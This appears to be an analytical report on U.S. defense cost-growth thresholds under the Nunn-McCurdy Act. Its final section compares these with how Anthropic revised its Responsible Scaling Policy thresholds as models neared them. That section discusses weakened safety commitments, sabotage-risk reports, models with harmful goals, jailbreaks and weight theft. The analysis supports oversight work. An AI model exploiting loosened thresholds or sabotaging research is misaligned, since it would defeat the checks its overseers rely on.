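These averages are not directly comparable. Some studies include unfinished programs, whose costs will probably rise further, and the studies differ in how they treat added capability. A 1992 IDA review, which Gansler and colleagues also discuss, covered development costs for 100 programs and production costs for 82, without adjusting for quantity. It showed no clear decline in total cost growth between the 1960s and the 1980s. Despite these differences, in every study the average program cost more than its estimate.

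The direction of the trend also depends on which decade's mix of weapons is used to weight the results. When Younossi and colleagues used the 1970s mix, which had more aircraft, development cost growth rose from about 50% in the 1970s to 60% in the 1990s. When they used the 1990s mix, which had more missiles and electronics, it fell from about 60% to 50% over the same period.

### How much of the growth was already in the first estimate

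Cost growth doesn't prove that the first estimate was unrealistic. The Pentagon may have decided to buy a better weapon, or managed the work badly.

In a 2018 study, McNicol tried to separate these causes for the 45 programs in the last row of the table, which began development when money was tight. Judging by a Pentagon database, about 12 of their 37 percentage points of growth came from decisions to change what the weapon could do. McNicol attributed at most 4 points to poor management and outside events, based on a comparison with programs that began when money was plentiful. That left about 21 points for unrealistic baselines, making them the largest cause, although McNicol reached this figure by subtraction and did not measure it directly.

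RAND's *Sources of Weapon System Cost Growth*, by contrast, attributed more than two-thirds of the cost growth in 35 mature programs to government decisions, mostly changes in quantity, requirements and schedule. Part of the disagreement comes from definitions, since IDA had already removed the effect of quantity changes. An unrealistic initial plan can also force a later schedule change, which RAND would count as a decision.

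Gansler and colleagues examined 71 programs that had been in development for at least three years at the end of 2007, of which 18 had breached a Nunn-McCurdy threshold. The Pentagon sorts cost changes into categories, and the "estimating" category covers revisions to earlier assumptions. Of the 45 programs with increases in this category, 17 had breached, compared with one of the other 26. The pattern held when they added to the 18 breaching programs another 13 that had avoided a breach in 2005 because of new baselines. Of these 31 programs, 27 had estimating increases.

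This is weaker evidence than it looks. Each program office decides how to label its own cost changes, so the same technical problem might count as "estimating" in one program and "engineering" in another. Gansler and colleagues also found that breaches were associated with changes in every other category they tested, which is expected because a program can hardly breach unless some of its costs rise.

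Breaches were also more common in large programs. Two of the 23 programs with baselines under $3.5 billion had breached, compared with 16 of the 48 larger ones. Gansler and colleagues suggest that smaller programs often attempt modest improvements, such as modernizing the C-130 transport aircraft, which dates from the 1950s. Larger ones more often depend on unproven capabilities, which are harder to price.

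### Why estimates start low

A new weapon needs both approval and money. The senior officials who approve programs don't have to fit them all under a binding spending limit, but the officials who set the budget do. Most of the competition therefore takes place in the budget process, among programs within the same military service. McNicol (2022), in *Root Causes of Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, argues that this competition gives program managers a motive to propose unrealistically low cost estimates when money is tight.

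A manager can lower the estimate without changing what the weapon is supposed to do. Estimators predict an aircraft's cost partly from its weight, so assuming a lighter aircraft makes it look cheaper. The manager can also assume larger yearly purchases than future budgets are likely to allow, or large savings from a new technique such as computer-aided design.

McNicol suggests that a senior official might accept such an estimate, despite credible evidence against it, because the alternatives may look worse. When the budget can't pay for all the forces and weapons the Pentagon is supposed to provide, officials would otherwise have to delay some programs, cancel others, buy more slowly or settle for less capable weapons. Starting a few programs with very optimistic baselines can seem reasonable by comparison, and McNicol allows that it sometimes is.

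Some officials also think later cost growth does little harm. If the budget is too small for the system the contract describes, the system may end up costing about the same as if the budget had been right from the start. McNicol partly accepted this argument in a 2018 study. But someone still has to find the missing money, usually by delaying, shrinking or canceling other programs. The only published estimate McNicol found put the cost of this disruption at 2% to 8% of the baseline, and later work suggested the upper end could be higher. An underfunded program that makes reasonable technical progress also tends to get its money eventually, whether or not it is the best use of the funds.

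Contractors have a similar motive. Gansler and colleagues list "buy-in", in which a company bids low to win a competition, among the recognized causes of cost growth. They also list pressure from superiors to reduce estimates.

Other estimates are too low because forecasting is hard. Estimators work largely from what similar parts of earlier weapons cost, and an unusual weapon may have no good precedent. Designs may also be too incomplete to price. The Navy committed more than $3.4 billion to six Constellation-class frigates before it had finished the ship's basic and functional design, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). In November 2025, the Navy announced it was ending work on four of them.

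GAO thinks the budget process encourages low initial estimates. The Pentagon has to secure long-range funding before it fully understands whether a program's technology, design, money and schedule fit together. It also has an incentive to sign large contracts quickly, so that the money doesn't go to another program. As a result, the Pentagon is most uncertain about a program at the start, when it also has the strongest motive to be optimistic.

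### Telling strategy from error

Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately understating a project's cost, or overstating its benefits, to win approval. IDA researchers discuss a similar idea, the "camel's nose" hypothesis, in which officials make a program look cheap or capable to get it started. Estimate gaming means choosing assumptions, methods or tests to keep a reported figure on the convenient side of a threshold. Both practices can produce the same low estimate as an honest mistake.

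Random errors would make about as many estimates too high as too low, so they can't explain overruns that persist for decades. Honest optimism could, because it consistently makes estimates too low. The way officials choose programs could also explain them. If officials favor the programs that look cheapest, they will tend to pick ones whose estimates happen to be too low, even if the estimators are right on average.

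A more revealing test is whether accuracy changes with the incentives. McNicol's 2022 paper compared 156 completed programs according to whether they began development when weapons funding was scarce or plentiful:

| Funding cycle | Unit-cost growth when funding was scarce | Unit-cost growth when funding was plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 1965–1986 | 46% | 18% |
| Fiscal 1987–2009 | 37% | 2% |

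Ordinary forecasting error should not depend so heavily on the budget, which suggests that competition for funds made the estimates less realistic. But part of the gap could arise because officials are choosier when money is scarce and pick the programs that look cheapest. The 2% figure probably also understates growth, because a program that began in the 2000s had to finish fairly quickly to be in the sample.

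McNicol's 2017 paper, which examined what happened to programs after they started, raises another difficulty. It excluded the 1960s and 1994 to 2000, when Pentagon policies were unusual. Among programs that began in lean years, costs grew by an average of only 16% in the first cycle and 13% in the second if the program finished before funding recovered. Costs grew by 42% and 51% if the program continued into a period of plentiful funding. If low initial estimates fully explained the cost growth, both groups should have overrun heavily.

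McNicol offers two explanations. A program short of money may deliver a less capable weapon to stay within its budget, then add the missing capability once money becomes available. In that case, the low estimate was still to blame. Alternatively, officials may have spent the extra money on improvements outside the original plan. The longer life of these programs does not seem to explain the difference by itself, because each year of plentiful funding went with about 5 percentage points of cost growth, compared with 1.6 points for each lean year. The data are not adjusted for changes in capability, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

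Direct evidence of intent is scarce. The 2009 reform required the Pentagon to investigate the root causes of the largest overruns, and analyses of 14 programs appeared over the next five years. They often identified an unrealistic assumption, such as an optimistic schedule, but the analysts could establish why officials had adopted it in only a few instances. The funding comparison is fairly good evidence that incentives affected the estimates, but it doesn't show whether the people who prepared them knew the estimates were wrong.

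### Whether the threshold lowered the estimates

Overruns were already large well before the Act. McNicol, Tate and colleagues (2016), in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Acquisition Policy and Process on Cost*, compared growth in procurement unit cost among programs that began development in lean years:

| Fiscal years when development began | Average growth | Number of programs |
|---|---|---|
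| 1964–1969 | 90% | 16 |
| 1970–1980 | 36% | 49 |
| 1987–1989 | 42% | 10 |
| 1990–1993 | 35% | 11 |

Cost growth fell sharply around 1970 and was about the same before and after Congress passed the Act in 1982. McNicol and colleagues credit the fall to reforms that David Packard, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, introduced in 1969. Packard banned contracts that fixed the price of both development and production in advance. A new "fly before you buy" policy also required more work on risky technologies before full development began. IDA has since concluded that the improvement probably came mainly from more realistic baselines.

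The improvement came mainly in the worst cases. Three of the 16 programs from the 1960s had growth of at least 143%, compared with one of the 70 programs in the other three rows. The 2016 study also found that average growth returned to 78% for programs begun in 1994–2000, when the Pentagon relaxed central oversight. It reached 113% for the six programs begun in 2001–2002, mostly because of one extreme case; the other five averaged 40%. McNicol's 2018 study, which counted only completed programs, found instead that Packard's improvement had lasted. But it left out four of the worst programs from the late 1990s because they were unfinished, so whether the improvement lasted is not fully settled.

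McNicol's 2022 paper estimated the effects of funding and policy together. Cost growth was 23 percentage points lower for programs that started when money was plentiful and 16 points lower for high-priority programs. Neither result met the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, since each had a 7% probability of arising by chance if there were no real effect. Growth was at least 54 points lower in every policy period after 1969 than in the late 1960s, and the statistical evidence for this difference was much stronger. The later periods did not differ significantly from one another. The effect of Packard's reforms therefore has firmer statistical support than the effect of funding, but the model explains only a quarter of the variation among programs.

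None of these models isolates the effect of the Nunn-McCurdy Act. The 2017 paper comes closest, because one of its policy periods ends in fiscal 1982 and the next begins in fiscal 1983. Unit-cost growth did not differ significantly between the two periods once McNicol separated years of tight funding from years of ample funding. The Pentagon was making other changes around the same time, so a small effect in either direction remains possible.

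Gansler and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Smirnoff and Hicks, which found that the Act reduced procurement overruns by 15% between 1982 and 1986 but had no effect on development overruns. Those were also years of a large defense buildup, when IDA would expect smaller overruns even without the Act. Most other studies find that reforms of this kind made no substantial difference.

The Act's incentives should have pushed first estimates upward. Suppose a program manager expects a weapon to cost $100 million per unit. If the manager submits that estimate, the program reaches a critical breach at $125 million. Submitting $120 million raises that limit to $150 million. Submitting $80 million lowers it to $100 million, so the program would breach even if the weapon cost exactly what the manager expected.

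A manager who worried only about the threshold would choose the highest estimate that reviewers would accept, since that would leave the most room for costs to grow before a breach. But a high estimate could keep the program from being funded at all, while a breach might be years away. Until 2006, officials could also make a breach less likely by resetting the baseline. The continued overruns after 1982 suggest that winning approval mattered more to managers than leaving room below the threshold.

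### Independent cost estimates

The Pentagon's main safeguard against low estimates is an independent cost estimate. For programs under the Secretary of Defense's office, the law requires this estimate to come from an organization that the military department running the program does not supervise, direct or control. Officials must consider it before approving full development and again before production. The Pentagon set up a central group for this work in 1972, and Congress made the estimates compulsory in 1983.

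The 2009 reform expanded the role of independent estimates when a program has a critical breach. To regain its milestone approval, the program now needs a certification that its costs are reasonable. According to Gansler and colleagues, an independent estimate must support that certification and state a confidence level, the estimated chance that the actual cost will not exceed the estimate. An estimate with 50% confidence should prove too low about half the time. Stating the level makes an optimistic estimate easier to recognize, although someone still has to judge the probability.

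Procurement costs grew less after 1972. In the 2005 study by McNicol and colleagues, growth averaged 30% for 15 programs from the years just before independent estimates could have had much influence, and 16% for the 40 programs from the following decade. The share of programs with growth of at least 30% fell from 40% to 20%, but was back to 38% by 1993–1997. McNicol and colleagues caution that the improvement may have come from closer review of the services' estimates rather than from the independent estimates.

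The study therefore checked the estimates directly. It looked at 63 programs that entered full development between 1985 and 1998 but found the necessary records for only 25. For each of those 25, it compared the service's estimate and the independent estimate with later procurement costs, after adjusting for inflation, quantity and optional improvements. It counted an estimate as acceptable if costs ended up within 25% of it, a limit based partly on the Nunn-McCurdy Act.

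| | Too low | Acceptable | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service's estimate | 8 | 15 | 2 |
| Independent estimate | 4 | 18 | 3 |

The services' large errors were mostly underestimates, while the independent estimators' were split almost evenly between underestimates and overestimates. The whole difference comes from eight programs for which the independent estimate was more than 10% higher than the service's. The service's figure proved too low in six of them but not in the other two. For the remaining 17 programs, the two estimates were usually close, and the study gave both the same score.

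The eight disagreements are also relevant to strategic misrepresentation. In six of them, an office with less at stake correctly warned of higher costs before development began. The services may still have believed their own figures, but the higher costs were foreseeable. Eight programs is a small sample, however, and some had unusual histories, including one that was cancelled during development.

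Higher estimates carry the risk of padding. If a program receives more money than it needs, it may spend the surplus, and the generous estimate will then look accurate. McNicol and colleagues looked for programs that had added capabilities without asking for more money, or lost funding without giving anything up. Of the 25 programs, they could test only the one whose whole procurement budget the Pentagon had based on the independent estimate. It showed neither sign of padding, and it still overran by 20% to 25%.

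A single program is weak evidence of how common padding is, but better evidence of how much influence independent estimates had in those years. The Pentagon had a higher independent estimate for eight programs and adopted it in full for at most one.

### Estimates in 2026

Cost increases still outnumber decreases. Of the 72 major programs with cost data in GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), 46 reported increases over the previous year, 16 reported decreases and 10 reported no change. The combined cost of the programs that GAO had also assessed a year earlier rose by $51.8 billion. If estimates were unbiased and nothing else changed, increases and decreases should be about equally common.

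However, these figures also reflect changes in the quantity bought and in how inflation was calculated. A decision to buy more aircraft carriers was one of the largest sources of cost growth among the 32 programs that GAO examined closely. One of the largest decreases came from a new inflation calculation for a Navy communications aircraft.

The Sentinel nuclear missile is a clearer example of a first estimate that was too low. It entered development in 2020, more than a decade after the 2009 reform. By June 2025 its expected cost had passed $129 billion, nearly $35 billion (about 37%) more than the initial estimate.

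Schedules have been similarly optimistic. GAO found that eight programs had delayed tests, production decisions or other interim steps without pushing back the weapon's official delivery date by a similar amount. It expects more of these delivery dates to slip. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered the faster "middle tier" route with immature technologies, which makes the route's five-year target hard to meet.

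## What happened to programs that crossed the threshold?

Nearly all programs that crossed the threshold continued. GAO counted 39 critical breaches between 1997 and 2009 and found only two programs that the Pentagon declined to certify. In 2009 Congress made termination the default, but the Secretary of Defense can still prevent it with a written certification. A program that continues can lawfully replace its original baseline with a higher one, but it loses its milestone approval and may take years to regain it.

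### From breach to certification

The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires the Secretary to consult the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the senior officers who decide what the military needs its weapons to do, before determining the root cause of a critical breach. When comparing the program with its alternatives, the Secretary counts only future costs. That is sound economics, but it favors an existing program because a replacement would have to start from the beginning. Nearly 40% of the breaches in GAO's count came after the decision to begin production, when there were fewer ways to restructure the program.

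Four of the five findings in a certification are the Secretary's own judgments. The Pentagon's director of cost assessment, who also works for the Secretary, makes the fifth, which is that the new cost estimate is reasonable.

The trigger is precise to the percentage point, but none of the findings limits what the program may cost. An alternative also counts only if it can meet the requirement as the Pentagon has defined it, so a narrow enough requirement rules out every cheaper option.

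Secretaries of Defense already certified programs before 2009, but the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of that year made termination the default. The Secretary now "shall terminate the program" unless a certification reaches Congress within the 60-day limit. The certification must come with the root cause analysis, the basis for each finding and supporting documents. Congress does not vote on it, and no outside body has to approve it.

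The root cause analysis gave more information about why a program's costs grew. Before the reform, the main explanation of an overrun was a set of general categories in a Selected Acquisition Report. According to the Congressional Research Service, those reports still varied from 2012 to 2022, with some giving technical details and others simply attributing the breach to cost growth.

The Pentagon may not sign new contracts, exercise options or expand existing contracts for a certified program until the program regains its milestone approval, unless the official responsible for the milestone personally decides that the restructuring requires it. The Pentagon must also tell Congress which other programs lost funding to cover the overrun.

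### Whether certification gives a program a fresh start

The baseline section of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* lets officials replace an original baseline only if unit cost under the revised plan has grown past the critical threshold. The Pentagon must then notify Congress in the next Selected Acquisition Report and give its reasons.

This exception depends on the size of the overrun, not on certification, but it only helps programs that are certified, because a terminated program has no use for a new baseline. A program that has lost its approval to enter development must also obtain that approval again, and the law requires a baseline first.

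A program that is 24% over its current baseline and 49% over its original one must keep its original baseline. But if its cost rises a few more percentage points and the Secretary certifies the program, officials can reset its recorded growth to zero.

The rule also changes the incentives for the people preparing the new estimate. Before a program starts, competition for funding encourages them to estimate low. But after a critical breach they have already suffered the penalty, and a higher estimate leaves more room before the next breach. The cost director's finding is a check on padding, as is the requirement to show that no cheaper alternative exists, because an inflated estimate makes alternatives look better.

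When Congress forgave the largest existing overruns in 2006, it required later reports on those programs to show the first baseline alongside its replacement. For resets after later breaches, the law's section on baselines requires only notice of the reset and the reasons for it.

### How many programs ended

The 74 breaches GAO counted involved 47 of the 134 major programs in those years. Thirty-five of these breaches were significant breaches, which require only a report. The Pentagon refused to certify the Navy Area missile defense program and terminated it because of poor performance and the prospect of further overruns and delays. It also refused to certify the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter. That program's estimate had assumed that Army production could speed up quickly because Bell would be building the same airframe for commercial customers, but the commercial business never appeared.

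The Pentagon ended five other programs that had breached, including the Comanche helicopter and the VH-71 presidential helicopter. GAO considered it unclear whether the breaches had led to those decisions. Even counting all seven, only about 15% of the programs that breached had ended by early 2011.

That is no higher than the rate for major programs in general. *Influences on the Timing and Frequency of Cancellations and Truncations* (McNicol 2017) covers 312 programs that entered development between fiscal 1965 and 2009. The government canceled 58 of them, or 19%, before they had produced any complete weapons beyond those for testing and development. The comparison is rough because some programs in GAO's count had only just breached and could still have ended later. GAO's figures also stop in the year that termination became the default, so they mostly reflect the earlier law.

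Most programs with very large cost overruns survived, though such overruns may have made cancellation somewhat more likely. *Evidence on the Effect of DoD Acquisition Policy and Process* (McNicol, Burns and Wu, 2015) includes cost estimates for 176 programs. Of the 50 whose unit cost had grown by at least 50%, ten (20%) were cancelled, compared with about 12% of the other 126. With samples this small, the gap could be due to chance. The 50% line also differs from the statutory threshold, because the paper's cost figures are adjusted for changes in quantity.

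Falling budgets were a better predictor of cancellation. McNicol counted 32 cancellations, about 2.3 a year, in fiscal 1986–1994 and 2009–2013, when procurement funding was declining, often sharply. In the other 38 years there were 26, about 0.7 a year.

These figures could understate the threshold's influence. A military service sometimes cancels a program because it expects the Secretary's office or Congress to cancel it anyway. The services initiated 36% of the cancellations, and if they made some of those for fear of a breach, the programs would never have reached a certification decision. The Pentagon can also keep a program but buy far fewer weapons. The F-22 fighter, which breached, counts as completed although the Air Force bought only 29% of the planned number. Of 162 completed programs, 24 delivered less than half of the planned quantity.

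### Whether restructuring fixed the problem

Eighteen of the 47 programs breached more than once. GAO counted a significant breach that grew into a critical one as two breaches, so a second breach doesn't always mean that a restructuring failed. Four breaches in one program are harder to explain that way.

The program with four breaches was SBIRS High, a group of satellites for detecting missile launches. In 2003 GAO found that it had been too immature to enter development. Its managers had been too optimistic about how much existing software they could reuse, how productive the programmers would be, and how well they understood the requirements. GAO also warned that the program was still at risk of overruns despite a restructuring, and more breaches followed. The Pentagon eventually listed SBIRS as an example of an inadequate baseline estimate.

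A 2017 RAND study summarized by the Congressional Research Service found that Air Force programs with extreme cost growth had typically received milestone B approval too early. Restructuring can correct a plan, but only after the Pentagon has spent years and large sums on a design it did not yet understand.

The Virginia-class attack submarine is a more hopeful case. The program had two breaches between 1997 and 2009, and the Navy kept buying the submarines, so it may be a success for a law meant to correct programs as well as end them. But the first breach did not prevent the second, and one can't tell from the number of breaches alone whether the reviews made later submarines cheaper.

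### The Sentinel missile

The Sentinel missile program shows how the process has worked since the 2009 reform. The Air Force and its lead contractor, Northrop Grumman, are developing the missile to replace the Minuteman III, which entered service in 1970. The Air Force plans to buy 659 missiles, including 25 for development and testing, and to deploy 400.

In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the Sentinel missile program was in critical breach. Its unit cost had risen by at least 37%, from $118 million to $162 million in 2020 dollars (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). Officials blamed the ground works rather than the missile. The Air Force had hoped to reuse much of the Minuteman infrastructure, but later analysis showed that much of it was too old or too expensive to upgrade (Hadley, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*, 2026).

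The Pentagon certified the program in July 2024 and estimated that a "reasonably modified" version would cost $141 billion. The first estimate was $118 million for each of 659 missiles, or about $78 billion. If both totals are in 2020 dollars, the cost had risen by about 81%, to roughly $214 million a missile. The 37% increase in GAO's 2026 annual assessment appears to be based on the January estimate, not the July one.

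The Secretary had little room to refuse, because the findings on national security and on cheaper alternatives were nearly settled before the cost-breach review began. Since fiscal 2017, Congress has required the Air Force to keep at least 400 intercontinental missiles deployed. The government's 2022 nuclear policy review had already concluded that any alternative to Sentinel would add risk and cost, and Air Force officials said in January 2024 that they saw no "viable" way to extend the Minuteman III's life over the long term.

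The rejected alternative has since come to look less far-fetched. GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) warns that Sentinel's delays may force the Air Force to operate the Minuteman III through 2050, 14 years longer than planned. The Air Force may therefore have to pay for a long extension as well as a new missile. This doesn't prove that termination would have been wiser, since Sentinel is supposed to serve until 2075 and keeping the old missiles working carries its own risks.

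Losing milestone approval led to changes in the program. The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment withdrew the approval and the program's baselines, and GAO sees the pause as a chance to finish designing the launch facilities and fix problems with design tools and performance requirements. In spring 2025 the Air Force decided to build 450 new silos instead of refurbishing the old ones. It may have to buy land for 120 of them, and in October 2026 it announced a supplement to the environmental review it had completed in 2023. The Army Corps of Engineers will reportedly take over managing some of the construction from Northrop Grumman.

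Work continued in the meantime. The Pentagon requested $4.6 billion for Sentinel for fiscal 2027, and by April 2026 Northrop Grumman was making rocket motors for the first flight tests and building a prototype silo. In February, GAO put the first flight in March 2028, about four years late. *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (Stassis, 2026) later reported that the program had assembled an inert missile upright and planned to begin flight testing in 2027.

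Losey (2026), in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*, reported in February that the Air Force aimed for a new milestone decision by the end of 2026. The general in charge of the program said in April that the cost estimate would be complete in the summer, but Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that new figures were still not ready. Wolfe (2026), in *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*, reported that an official described approval as near on December 5. Almost three years after the breach, the program still had no new approval for development.

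When approval comes, Sentinel will get a new baseline. If officials set it at $214 million a missile, the threshold for the next critical breach will be about $267 million, more than twice the first estimate. Officials decided to build new silos after the July 2024 estimate, so the actual figure could be quite different.

### Why breaches became less common

Breaches fell by more than half after the period that GAO studied. The Congressional Research Service reports 24 in the ten years from 2012, half of them critical. It also notes that more than half of the breaches it could identify came in the production phase, which makes a rough comparison by phase possible:

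| Average per year | 1997–2009 | 2012–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All breaches | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| Critical breaches | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Before production | about 3.5 | at most 1.1 |
| In production | about 2.2 | at least 1.3 |

Without the surge of 11 to 13 breaches that the 2006 amendment exposed, the earlier average would still have been nearly five a year. From 2007 to 2009, after the surge, the average was 5.7 a year.

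The smaller number of programs explains only a little more of the decline in breaches. The Pentagon reported on 81 major programs in 2003, and GAO had cost data for 72 in 2026. The mix of programs probably mattered more than the total. Breaches before production fell by about two-thirds, while breaches during production fell by 40% at most, as one would expect if fewer new programs were starting. Procurement funding in fiscal 2013 was about 55% of its 2008 level, and officials canceled 11 programs between fiscal 2009 and 2013, some of which might otherwise have breached later.

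The 2009 reform strengthened independent cost estimates, and better first estimates would also reduce breaches early in a program's life. But they can't explain the start of the decline, because breaches had already fallen to about two a year in 2011–2015, and few programs that began under the new rules would have had time to breach by 2011. Better estimates may have helped keep breaches rare afterward, although Sentinel's first estimate was far too low.

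Congress created the exempt "middle tier" route after the fall in breaches, so it can't explain the fall either. It may have kept some breaches out of the count since then.

New baselines fit the timing of the decline better. Programs had 18 critical breaches between 2006 and 2009, and each could lead to a new original baseline. Congress had also forgiven about 25 programs in January 2006. Some programs belong to both groups and others soon ended, but many of the roughly 80 major programs must have entered the 2010s with little recorded cost growth. They could then overrun again for some time before reaching a threshold. How much of the decline this explains is unknown.

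The case that programs really improved rests partly on earlier warnings. By 2011 the Joint Staff, which supports the military's most senior officers, had started reviewing some programs when their cost estimates rose more than 10% above the current baseline or 25% above the original. Officials told GAO it was too early to know whether this prevented critical breaches, though they thought the reviews could. An early review gives managers time to cut costs, but also to order fewer units or find other ways to stay under the statutory limit.

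Costs can also grow a lot even when few programs breach the thresholds. Defense Daily describes a set of reports on 78 programs in which none reached the level that could force a restructuring, which the Pentagon called a first in recent history. Their combined cost had still risen by nearly $40 billion, or 2.4%, with larger planned orders among the main reasons. Sentinel counts as only one breach, although its cost rose by about $63 billion between the first estimate and the one in July 2024.

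On balance, tight budgets, fewer new programs and fresh baselines explain the sudden fall at least as well as better cost control does. The Act clearly exposes overruns and makes the Pentagon reconsider its plans, but the evidence that it keeps costs down is much weaker.

### The law since the fiscal 2026 defense act

Congress overhauled much of defense procurement law in the defense act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, but the presumption of termination survived. PolicyRisk's *Breach of Critical Cost Growth Threshold* (2026), a summary of the U.S. Code updated in April, still lists it.

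The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act changed which programs the cost-breach law covers by raising the spending levels that define a major defense acquisition program. In *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, an analysis for the law firm Holland & Knight, Wilson (2025) expects the higher thresholds to leave fewer programs under strict requirements. A program that falls below the new levels will not have to report a breach, however fast its unit cost grows, unless the Secretary designates it as a major program.

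The act also created portfolio acquisition executives, who oversee groups of related programs. Wilson describes this as a move away from program-by-program oversight, but the Nunn-McCurdy Act still measures the cost of individual programs. With fewer programs covered, a further decline in breaches would be even weaker evidence that the Pentagon was controlling costs.

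## How have AI companies changed their thresholds as models approached them?

AI companies have often revised their thresholds, and several of the most important revisions came when models were close to the old ones. Anthropic, which has the fullest public record, revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. It dropped or relaxed some requirements just before they were due to take effect, but it also added thresholds and strengthened outside review. In November 2026 it declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

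| Version of Anthropic's policy | Main changes | Effect on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Longer testing interval; self-replication no longer triggers safeguards; new threshold for AI research | Mixed |
| 2.1, March 2025 | AI research threshold split in two; new threshold for help to state weapons programs | Mostly tightened |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Loosened |
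| 3.0, February 2026 | Lower AI research threshold and pause commitment dropped; regular risk reports added | Mostly loosened |
| 3.1, April 2, 2026 | AI research threshold redefined | Clarified, with some change in substance |
| 3.2, April 29, 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tightened |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons rewritten | Mixed |
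| 3.4, July 2026 | Extra condition for the AI research threshold; fewer staff see full risk reports; redactions must be disclosed | Mostly loosened |

### Anthropic's revisions in 2024 and 2025

In October 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six. It explained that the shorter limit had pushed teams to run tests often instead of improving them.

Anthropic had recently missed the old deadline by three days, one of four shortfalls it disclosed along with the revision. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, the company had not designed its tests to establish the required safety buffer, which was room for a sixfold increase in effective compute before a model reached a dangerous level. The new policy dropped the sixfold figure because, according to Anthropic, nobody could yet predict such a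 margin with confidence.

Relaxing a rule right after breaking it resembles a baseline reset. But Anthropic disclosed these lapses itself and judged that they posed minimal risk. Its models also had not yet reached the level that required stronger safeguards.

In the same revision, Anthropic stopped requiring stronger safeguards for models capable of autonomous replication, meaning they could copy themselves and keep running without human help. The ability would instead prompt only further testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that this level of ability was less dangerous than it first thought. Anthropic also replaced fixed tests with a duty to show that each model was far enough below the thresholds, which put the burden of proof on the company but let it choose the evidence.

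In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also withdrew a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before it built models at the level below. It argued that dangerous abilities don't appear in neat groups, so it would instead review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

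Anthropic's May 2025 revision changed a required safeguard but did not change the thresholds. The company's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard included protections against the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Those protections had been required to stop every kind of thief the standard covered, which left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The revision left out all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic could meet the standard without showing that its own skilled employees could not steal a model.

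Later that month, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time. It had argued that the main biological danger was many users getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it only when the standard was about to apply. However, it activated the safeguards as a precaution, before it was sure a model had crossed the threshold.

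### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has rewritten its AI research threshold more often than any other:

| Version | What would cross the threshold | Reference point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, lower level | A model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | An entry-level researcher |
| 2.1, upper level | A model could dramatically accelerate effective scaling | Progress in 2018–2024 |
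| 3.0 | A model could compress two years of progress into one | Progress in 2018–2024 |
| 3.1 | Models could replace the whole research staff at competitive cost, or the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | The pace expected without significant help from AI |
| 3.4 | The same, with a stricter test for doubling | That pace, and also the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed significantly |

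On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower level, but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out a crossing with confidence. Crossing it would have required the company to write an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from a model with harmful goals and explaining how the company had mitigated them. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the lower level. It had only one AI research threshold, which GovAI identifies as the company's earlier working definition of the upper level.

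This is the clearest case of a threshold disappearing as a model approached it. Anthropic kept some of the work that the lower level would have required. On the day it announced its decision about Opus 4.6, it published a report on the model's sabotage risk, having already promised similar reports for more capable models. Version 3.0 required regular Risk Reports whether or not a model had crossed a threshold. But a Risk Report only has to describe the risk and justify the decision to proceed, whereas the affirmative case had to explain how Anthropic had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

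In version 3.0, Anthropic also wrote that it might make sense to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that would trigger less demanding safeguards. The lower level had been an earlier threshold, but it had not proved easy to measure.

In May 2026 METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release, because it found the evidence in Anthropic's own report inadequate. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Dropping the threshold therefore probably did not expose anyone to serious danger from that model, but it removed a duty that would have applied to its successors.

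Readers had pointed out that Anthropic's threshold of compressing two years of progress into one could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) clarified that it meant the pace of progress.

The two readings set very different thresholds, because progress also depends on computing power. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) roughly estimates that algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast as before if they alone are to double the overall pace. If researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, and computing power stays the same, labor must grow by the square of that speedup, or about four to nine times. Cotra thinks the true figure may now be around ten, since each new improvement is harder to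 find than the last. Under the other reading, doubling researchers' productivity would have been enough, and a model would have crossed the threshold much sooner.

Anthropic's choice was the more natural reading of the old text, which referred to two years of "AI progress". But version 3.1 also changed the reference point from the pace of progress in 2018–2024, which anyone can study, to the pace Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing much to research, which nobody can observe. Anthropic wrote on its website that its clarifications did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

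At least one of these changes made the threshold easier to cross. Version 3.1 counted a doubling that Anthropic only expected, so the company no longer had to wait for a model that could achieve it.

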